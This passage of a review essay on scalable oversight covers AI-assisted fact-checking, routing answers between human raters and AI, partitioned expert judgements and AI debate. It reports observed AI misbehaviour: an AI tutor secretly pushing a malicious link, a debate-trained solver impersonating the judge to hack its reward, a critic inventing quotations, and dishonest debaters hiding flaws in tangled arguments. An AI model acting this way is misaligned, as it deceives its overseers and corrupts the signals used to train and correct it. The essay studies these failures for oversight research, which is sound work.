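| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

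(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.) Search results with quotes were the only help that clearly raised overall accuracy, and they did so without making people less accurate when the AI was wrong. The gain equals about 50 Elo points by the earlier conversion, or six months of AI progress at 100 points a year.

Showing people the AI's reasoning along with its verdict helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on four in ten of the sentences it judged, so the harm cancelled most of the benefit. Showing the verdict alone caused no clear over-reliance, but adding reasoning or a confidence score did.

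Suppose a rater is checking whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The rater can easily compare a quote that gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg with another that gives the content of 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 mg. If the AI has misread one of the numbers, a rater who sees only the quotes may still read it correctly, but may not check if the AI also provides a fluent explanation and a verdict. The citations that misled doctors in the dermatology experiment also came with an answer.

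Raters over-relied on the AI even though the instructions included several warnings that it could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of raters who were at least 80% accurate. This didn't reduce over-reliance, though it seemed to make unassisted raters more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong.

The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotes, and took the majority vote for each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, 3.6 points better than the AI alone, or about 69 more correct sentences. At five ratings per sentence and 15 ratings an hour, the 280 sentences would take about 93 hours, so each extra correct label takes about 80 minutes of paid work. That may be reasonable for a test set that a laboratory will use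 for years, but it is expensive for routine training data.

### Practice overtakes the help

In a later round, individual raters from the same pool, working without help, were accurate on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful sentences, unassisted raters now scored 74.1%, and the search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full report, with its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

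Routing doubtful sentences to raters still worked when the raters were unassisted. Accuracy on the whole set was 90.3%, compared with 90.5% when raters had search results and quotes.

This makes the earlier 91.3% harder to interpret. That round was open to previous participants, and individuals with the quotes scored 75.1% on the doubtful sentences. Practised raters later did almost as well without the quotes. The quotes probably help beginners, because the original groups worked at the same time and differed by six points. But practice may explain much of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%.

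The rise in unassisted accuracy equals about 80 Elo points, which is more than the beginners gained from the quotes. Practice may not explain all of the rise, because less able raters may have dropped out. Still, a laboratory could keep its experienced raters without building anything. An aid for them would have to supply something they couldn't easily find themselves, and a fact-checker based on a current model might do that.

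### The same methods on other tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on 1,886 questions. Some required factual research, expert scientific knowledge or careful reading of long stories. Others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and at least three people answered it too. The 420 participants were not experts. They could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some "unassisted" answers may have had AI help.

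The researchers left one set of simple factual questions out of the routing tests because the AI scored 98.3% on it, leaving people almost nothing to correct. They also reserved some questions for setting thresholds. On the remaining 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority was right 49.9% of the time.

The best routing method scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points. That is about four questions and could easily be due to chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing could have added almost nine points.

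The router relied mainly on the AI's stated confidence. On the transcripts, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was useless for routing them at any threshold.

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But the improvement came mostly from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. On questions the AI got wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

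The AI's suggestions did little to improve oversight, although people's use of them didn't count as over-reliance by the usual test. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

The other kind of help split each question into smaller ones. The AI answered those it was confident about, left the rest for the person, and then combined all the answers into a final one. This suits a question like "Who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born?", which requires finding her birth year first. On the factual research questions, the human majority's accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, though there were only 20 questions.

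On the transcripts, the majority judged nine of 17 correctly without help, but got all 17 wrong with the subtasks. The sample is tiny, but the cause of the failure is clear. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while they discussed gardening. People were supposed to judge the tutor's behaviour, but the assisting AI gave them ten questions about matters such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, none of which concerned that behaviour.

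People and the AI tended to notice different kinds of deception. People were better at spotting an assistant that steered a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at noticing suspicious links and wrong amounts in routine office work. This suggested that a router might do better by using the type of task.

### How much people could add on safety tasks

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a larger study with 3,957 items and 416 raters. Its tasks were closer to overseeing AI. Raters judged whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and whether an agent had secretly done something harmful. Other tasks involved cultural knowledge or guessing which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer became the committee's verdict.

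The researchers wanted tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes, so they left out those where a model scored 70% or more in screening. High AI accuracy was the most common reason for rejecting a dataset. The results therefore describe tasks that AI is still bad at, which will become fewer as models improve.

Shi and colleagues use two quantities to describe what people can contribute. The *opportunity* is the share of all items on which the committee is right and the AI is wrong. The *risk* is the share on which the committee is wrong and the AI is right. For unassisted committees and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the items divide as follows:

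| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

An ideal router, which picks the right answer whenever either side has it, keeps everything the AI gets right and adds the opportunity:

65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Always choosing the committee's answer would also capture the whole opportunity, but it would incur the whole risk, so accuracy would be 65.3% + 12.7% − 15.5% = 62.5%, the committee's own score. A real router improves on the AI only if the human answers it chooses fix more errors than they introduce.

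Some of the opportunity involves errors that an overseer should catch. On robot instructions that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet also erred in the other direction, labelling 31 honest reports about share trading as deceptive when people had judged them correctly.

On seven of the eight datasets, the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did, although Gemini was more accurate than the committees overall.

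### Fewer corrections with help

Shi and colleagues tested improved versions of both kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons. The display put the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence, to discourage people from just accepting the answer Sonnet rated highest. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, explained why each part mattered and suggested answers only for the parts where its confidence was high.

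| | Three candidates (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy, without and with help | 62.5%, 61.7% | 62.5%, 64.5% |
| Change when the AI was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Correction rate, without and with help | 36.7%, 20.6% | 36.2%, 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but committees corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. The two drops in the correction rate equal about 140 and 123 Elo points, or 17 and 15 months of AI progress at 100 points a year.

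Even an ideal router can't recover the lost corrections if it has only the assisted verdicts. With the three candidates, the opportunity for improvement falls from 12.7% to about 7.1% of all items, so an ideal router would score 72.4% instead of 78.0%.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected data for each condition in a separate study, and it isn't clear from their records whether they assigned people at random. On the robot tasks, for instance, 11 people worked without help and 43 with the subtasks, so a few unusually good unassisted raters could have affected the result.

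The aids also couldn't search the web, although the models used for comparison could on the factual tasks. On one set of factual research questions, committees with the three candidates scored 26 points lower than those without help. An aid with web search would presumably have done better. But Jain and colleagues found a similar fall in corrections when raters saw reasoning and a verdict, so the help itself probably caused at least some of the decline.

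One conversation shows how this could happen. A user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and the AI chose "statistically less likely", which assumed that the user was male. When the user then asked about their own gender, the AI replied that it had no information about it. All three unassisted raters recognised the reply as deceptive. Sonnet's top suggestion was that the reply was truthful, and two of the three assisted raters agreed, even though the screen also showed the correct answer and the reason for it.

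When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deceptive messages. Shuffling the answers and hiding the confidence scores evidently doesn't stop people from being drawn to the same wrong answer as the AI, perhaps because the AI's reasons for it sound more convincing.

The subtasks were meant to direct people to the parts the AI couldn't do, but Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks on the cultural questions. People mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

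### Why the routers missed the corrections

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and AI answers.

The detailed results are a little more encouraging. The next table shows a simple rule that compares five answers from Sonnet with three from an unassisted human committee and chooses the side whose answers agree more with each other. The figures are percentages correct on the test items.

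| Task | Sonnet | Committee | Router | Ideal router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual research | 81.2 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 91.2 |
| Cultural knowledge | 72.8 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 83.7 |
| Robot safety | 78.3 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 88.3 |
| Deceptive messages | 46.6 | 46.9 | 48.0 | 61.5 |
| Preferred replies | 53.4 | 46.1 | 52.4 | 70.4 |
| All eight datasets | 67.0 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 79.1 |

This router beat both Sonnet and the committee on factual research and cultural knowledge. On robot safety, it did slightly better than Sonnet but much worse than the committee, so a laboratory would have done better to use the committee alone. Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the rule favoured the AI in ties. Together, these blocked 39 corrections that people could have made on unsafe tasks.

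Calibrating an AI's confidence scores, which means adjusting them to match its average accuracy, doesn't necessarily help a router choose which answers to send to people. An AI that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all get the same score.

The researchers also tried routing questions by content. They gave an AI model a list of the human and AI strengths that Xu and colleagues had observed and asked it to choose who should answer. On average, this did about as well as using the AI alone. Across the tasks on robot safety, deceptive messages and hidden sabotage, the content-based routers and the self-agreement rule all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections.

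### Why fact-checking was easier

The DeepMind study succeeded partly because people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low. On those 280 sentences, the human majority beat the AI by 11 points. But on the low-confidence questions that Xu and colleagues used, the unassisted human majority scored 35.2% and the AI 37.7%. Sending low-confidence questions to people achieves little if they do no better than the AI.

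Evidence outside the AI also helps raters check facts. They can look up how much vitamin C is in a strawberry, but not whether an assistant in a private transcript was being deceptive. The later studies fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues' routing raised accuracy on their factual research questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as in the DeepMind study. Routing also helped Sonnet most on factual research, as the table above shows. But when Shi and colleagues paired people with Gemini, which scored 89.2% on those questions, the same rule added only 0.4 points. As AI fact-checkers improve, people may have less to add, even on factual questions.

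The aids also differed in content. DeepMind's best aid supplied quotes and left the conclusion to the rater, while the later aids offered possible answers or filled in parts of the solution. None of these studies tested whether evidence without a verdict helps raters detect deception. For the conversation about eating disorders, such an aid could show the two contradictory replies side by side.

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers measured success. Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues each chose their thresholds on one set of questions and reported results on another, which is a stricter test than using the same questions for both.

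### Preserving independent corrections

If the AI's own answer stays available, its accuracy is a and the human correction rate is c, an ideal router's accuracy is

a + (1 − a) × c

Helping the human raises this only if it raises c. An aid that makes people better at agreeing with correct AI answers adds nothing, because the router already has those answers.

An aid should therefore make errors easier to see without drawing people towards the AI's conclusion. Quotes, test results and contradictory passages can do this. If the aid divides the task into parts, at least one part has to address the question the overseer is there to answer, such as whether the assistant is behaving suspiciously.

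A laboratory can also save each person's verdict before showing them any help. The medical trials gave mixed evidence on whether answering first stops people from abandoning correct answers. But if the first answer is saved, a router can still use it after the person changes their mind. Recording both answers would also show whether the aid added or removed corrections, as long as people put real effort into the first answer.

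To catch errors in the AI's high-confidence answers, people also need to check some of those answers. In the DeepMind study, a random 5% of them would have been about 82 sentences, containing roughly six errors. Checking them would correct very few mistakes, but it would let the laboratory roughly estimate how many it was missing.

Laboratories would have to repeat these tests as raters gain experience and models change. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a moving target, and their own aid stopped helping within a few rounds of the same experiment.

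### Experts who only rule answers out

Another approach lets people contribute even when none of them can solve the problem. Suppose an AI diagnoses patients whose illnesses could belong to any of four fields of medicine. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial judgements.

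Each expert is responsible for one of K possible answers. For each question, the researchers pick an expert at random and ask only whether that expert's answer is correct. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out a random wrong one.

Let q be the share of questions with a "no" on which the AI avoided the option that the expert ruled out. The AI's estimated accuracy is then

(K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

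With four options and q = 90%, this gives an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. When the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong options, and the expert has a one in three chance of ruling out that one. So if experts catch the AI on 10% of questions, it must be wrong on about 30%.

These judgements carry less information than full answers, so more of them are necessary. To match the precision of n full answers when the AI's accuracy is A, the number required is

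(1 + (K − 2) / A) × n

For four options and an AI that is right 70% of the time, that is about 3.9 judgements for each full answer, rising to about 12.4 with ten options. The method could still be worth using if nobody can supply full answers, or if each one requires a meeting of several specialists. Yin and colleagues also give ways to combine the full answers from experts who said yes with the partial ones from those who said no.

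They tested the estimates on standard AI benchmarks and on questions from finance and medicine. They also used the estimated accuracy as a score in an automated search for ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting systems performed better. So narrow experts could help train an AI as well as test it.

The method avoids over-reliance because experts can judge the question without seeing the AI's answer. But it depends on experts correctly ruling out options. With four options, an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimated accuracy by three points, and the effect grows with the number of options.

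It also measures accuracy across many questions but finds only some of the individual errors. In the example, if the experts rule out one option on each of 1,000 questions, they catch 100 of the AI's wrong answers and miss another 200 among the 900 that passed. Someone must also be able to list the possible answers in advance and assign each to one field. That is feasible for a diagnosis, but much harder for a research plan whose main flaw lies in how two fields interact.

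## AI debate before human judges

When nobody knows in advance where an answer might be wrong, a second AI can look for the flaw and debate it with the first before a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. A critic like CriticGPT only reports faults, whereas in a debate the other side can reply to each criticism and the judge hears both.

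### How a debate works

Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and developers would train both systems to win.

Suppose two AIs debate where the judge should go on holiday. One argues for Alaska and the other for Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first AI points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can weigh both points, even though they might never have thought of either.

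The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one part that fails. If the claim is true, honesty is the best way to win.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate could work on a problem far beyond the judge's abilities. Suppose an AI claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but an opposing AI can ask the first how many there are in each half of the range, and at least one of those figures must be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong figure, and the two AIs repeat the process. After about 20 halvings, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

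Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took (a class called PSPACE). A judge who checks one AI's answer without an opponent can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check (NP). Real debaters and judges are not perfect, so Irving and colleagues treat their central claim as one to test by experiment.

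### Arguments too tangled to refute

In the prime-counting example, the opponent has to know which half contains the false figure. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often keep the opponent from locating the mistake. For every physics question they studied, it seemed possible to build a long argument that had to contain a mistake, though neither side could find it. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

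They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number that a computer can quickly prove is not prime, although finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and splits the claim in two, saying that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which half could also factor the number.

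A judge might see through that example, because factoring is famously hard. In a less obvious version, the dishonest debater makes, say, ten supporting claims. Each would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Since the answer is wrong, about five of the claims are false, but nobody has worked out which.

Suppose the finished argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check 20. The judge has a 2% chance of seeing the false step. Otherwise, the judge sees 20 correct steps, as in an honest argument of the same length. Rejecting all long arguments wouldn't solve this, because honest debaters need them too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out some honest arguments that had around 30 steps when less than half finished. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 independent steps should be only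 about 55% sure that all of them are correct.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) fixed one problem with the original theory of debate, which assumed that an honest AI could do an astronomical amount of computation. In the paper's protocols, the honest AI needs only a manageable amount, even against a dishonest AI that can do vastly more. One AI works through a computation step by step, and some of the steps can be human judgements. The opponent can challenge any step, and the judge checks only the challenged step.

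This guarantee applies where an honest AI can write out such a computation. It doesn't cover an AI that knows an answer from long experience but can't break its reasons into steps a layperson could follow, which Barnes and Christiano consider a common situation for experts. The checking could also take a lot of work. In the version of the protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), settling a challenge to one human judgement would take roughly 20 million samples of that judgement, even if errors don't grow as they pass through later steps. Proofs like this concern how the work grows with the size of the problem, so a practical version might need far fewer samples. A later design, prover-estimator debate, aims to reduce the risk from tangled arguments, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

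### Early experiments with hidden texts

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people one or two turns of debate about short stories from QuALITY, the reading test used in the first sandwiching experiment, and found no significant improvement. Debate did better when the debaters had the story and the judge didn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had mostly student debaters argue before judges who could see only short quotes. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy, where a single debater argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters and software that verified their quotes. People scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with neither. By the earlier conversion, the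 rise from 60% to 88% equals about 276 Elo points, or 33 months of AI progress at 100 points a year. But some of the benefit probably came from showing judges the relevant passages. When Kenton, Siegel and others tested debate in 2024 on tasks where judges could see all the relevant information, the gains were smaller, though their judges were AI models instead of people.

### Judges with strong opinions

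In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a topic people hold strong opinions about, unlike a story they have never read. They asked 68 people whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In each session, a participant gave a first answer, went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and answered again. GPT-4o played all the AI roles and had reference sources to cite. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions, each lasting about 11 minutes.

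| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

The gain from debate equals about 54 Elo points, or six and a half months of progress at 100 points a year. Debate was also ten points ahead of consultancy overall, but among sceptics the lead was under five points and could be due to chance.

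Debate did better than consultancy mainly because it led fewer people away from the truth. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Even when people were highly confident in a correct first answer, they abandoned it 13% of the time after a debate and 27% of the time after a consultancy.

The comparison between debate and consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant argues for a falsehood. The paper's counts show that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people reacted the same way to a consultant that was right more often, it would need to be right about 70% of the time to match debate's overall accuracy. A current chatbot would probably be right more often than that about COVID-19. But on the claims it got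 wrong, its users would still be right only 37% of the time, so consultancy could be more accurate than debate overall and still be a poor way to catch errors.

People were overconfident under both methods. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Giving every claim a 50% chance of being true would score 0.25, so people's stated confidence after a debate was only slightly more informative than that.

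### Ten unfamiliar technologies

The largest recent study with human judges used topics on which people have weaker opinions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Across five experiments, 507 people chose the statement they believed, then chose again after a debate or consultancy.

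Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each, so a debate takes two or three minutes to read. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government only funded exploratory research, then concluded that such flights weren't viable. One debater cited Concorde's commercial flights, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

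These are the results for people who judged alone. The last two columns count those who changed their answers.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Only the first of these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests). Of the 23 people in that group who changed their answers, 19 switched to the correct one. Some of them would have done so by chance, because more people started out wrong than right. If 23 people had switched at random, 13 or 14 would have ended up with the correct answer. So the debates probably helped, but by less than 16 points.

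The final score of 57.6% is weaker evidence. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the true figure could be 50%, the same as guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. On final scores alone, debate leads by nine points, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

In two of the other experiments, participants also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with anyone, so they can be added to the sample. This gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly better than guessing. The gain equals about 71 Elo points, or eight and a half months at 100 points a year.

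The researchers also balanced the groups by prior belief. Before seeing the specific statements, people said whether they thought, for example, that supersonic aircraft had ever existed. Where the split was uneven, the researchers randomly dropped some responses so that about half of each group held the true general belief and half the false one. This let them measure changes in both directions, but it makes the average accuracy somewhat artificial. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the true belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the false one. A laboratory whose reviewers rarely held such misconceptions would see higher accuracy and probably a smaller gain.

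The second group is more worrying for oversight, because people who started with a false belief were still wrong more often than right after reading a correct case from a strong AI model.

An accuracy of 58.6% is far from reliable. A developer who trained a model on single verdicts like these would reward the false statement about four times in ten. Accuracy was 75% among people who were at least 85% confident after a debate, but keeping only their verdicts meant discarding nearly three-quarters of the total.

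Carro and colleagues' experiment may underestimate what a working reviewer could do. Participants watched two fluent AIs contradict each other about facts and were told not to look anything up, while Khan and colleagues' judges had verified quotes to rely on. A reviewer with a search engine could have confirmed in seconds that Concorde flew. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them.

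### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI models. With no beliefs planted in their instructions, the models scored as follows:

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

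Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The paper's title contrasts people, who corrected themselves, with AI models that did not. But five of the six models finished at least 20 points above the human judges, probably because the models had learned the facts in training. Asking one of those five would have been a better way to get correct answers to these questions than relying on the human judges.

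The researchers also had models imitate a mistaken person by instructing them to hold a false belief. Under this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The prompt included instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so these results may partly reflect how each model handled the conflict.

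### Voting and discussion

Several judges together might do better than one who is right less than 60% of the time. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Both gains had a corrected p-value of 0.028.

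The researchers formed these groups after collecting the data, so nobody voted, and the advantage of weighting came from two of the 72 groups. Much of the rise from 45.8% came from the debate rather than the voting. The better comparison is with single judges after a debate, who were right 58.6% of the time. Weighted voting adds about seven percentage points to that, or 49 Elo points, but requires three times as much human reading.

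More judges would help only if they made different mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, very close to the result for simple voting. By the same calculation, 90% accuracy would take about 55 judges. But people often share misconceptions. A group's weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members held the true general belief, but only 44% of the time when most held the false one. Adding more people with the same false belief could lower the second figure further.

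Discussion was less useful than voting. In one experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could be due to chance.

Experiments with panels of AI judges showed why discussion can fail. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority often gave in to the majority, and they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Requiring three such judges to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models and given different backgrounds. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds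 together, so it isn't clear which helped.

### Training AI systems with debate

The experiments so far used debate to help a judge decide. Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train the debaters, and in 2026 researchers tried training capable models this way.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker Gemini judge. One copy of the model solved each problem and another criticised the solution. The judge then gave eight verdicts. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

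| Source of rewards | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training on the weak judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. Its larger benefit came later in training, when the critic kept accuracy near its peak. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the rewards kept rising, a pattern called reward hacking. Less than a third of the way through training, the solver had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge in about 90% of its solutions. Stable accuracy matters where nobody has the correct answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

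The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words, but such limits can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers believe that without such restrictions, hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training.

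When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge more accurate and recovered most of the lost performance, although the solver also used capital letters and made accusations.

Instructions made little difference to what the models eventually learned. A critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway, because it earned rewards only when the solver lost. The same incentive to win had a good effect on a solver told to give wrong answers. It learned to solve the problems instead, since that was the easier way to win.

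Other researchers have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They also cite Gould and others, who selected the best of many attempts instead of training the models. Criticism improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate without any training, on programming and logic problems, and found a clear benefit in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. The judges approved wrong answers seven to ten percentage points less often, so training on their verdicts would reward fewer errors. Replies after the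 first criticism made no measurable difference, so a single critic would have worked as well with less computation.

All of these judges were AI models. People might notice a solution that impersonates the judge, but they have their own weaknesses, and a training run requires far more verdicts than they could give. Irving and colleagues suggested training a reward model on people's verdicts to supply the rest. The debaters would then compete to convince that model, and could learn to exploit its mistakes as well as those of the people it imitates.

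### Whether stronger debaters help or mislead

Debate will help human judges more as AI systems improve if stronger debaters make the judges' verdicts more accurate, but it could make oversight worse over time if stronger debaters are simply better at winning.

Michael and colleagues have the most direct human evidence that skill helps. They compared skilled human debaters with GPT-4, which was a poor debater and often repeated the same quotes. (The table gives judges' accuracy.)

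| | GPT-4 | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 78% | 84% |
| Consultancy | 80% | 74% |

Greater skill at arguing seems to have helped the judge when there was an opponent but hurt when there wasn't. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. However, the differences between the human and AI debates could be due to chance, and the researchers ran the conditions partly at different times and with different people.

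Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with many more debaters. They made 20 debaters from four AI models, for example by having a model write up to 16 arguments and keeping the most persuasive. As debaters became more persuasive, the side with the right answer gained a larger advantage and judges became more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. But the judges in these comparisons were AI models, and the debaters could always support a true answer with quotes from the story.

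The judges' mistakes suggest a limit to how much stronger debaters can help people. Michael and colleagues examined the debates in which human judges chose the wrong answer, some of which had more than one problem. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a stronger debater might fix. But in 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater made, and in 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition. Greater skill might help the honest debater explain things more clearly, but it would presumably also help the dishonest one find false intuitions.

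Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant defending a solution or attacking it. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained directly to do so. An AI that can identify the right answer can therefore still struggle to convince a weaker judge of it. This fits the calculations by Engels and colleagues, in which success at overseeing AI debates fell as the gap in ability widened.

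Nobody has yet shown the same people debates on the same questions by successive generations of AI models, and comparing existing studies can't replace that experiment. People were much less accurate when judging debates by Claude Opus 4.5 in Carro and colleagues' study than debates by GPT-4 Turbo in Khan and colleagues' study, but the tasks differed and only the judges in Khan and colleagues' study had verified quotes.

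Differences between judges may matter as much as differences between debaters. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all 36. Many of the other judges' errors looked preventable. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped the debate after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

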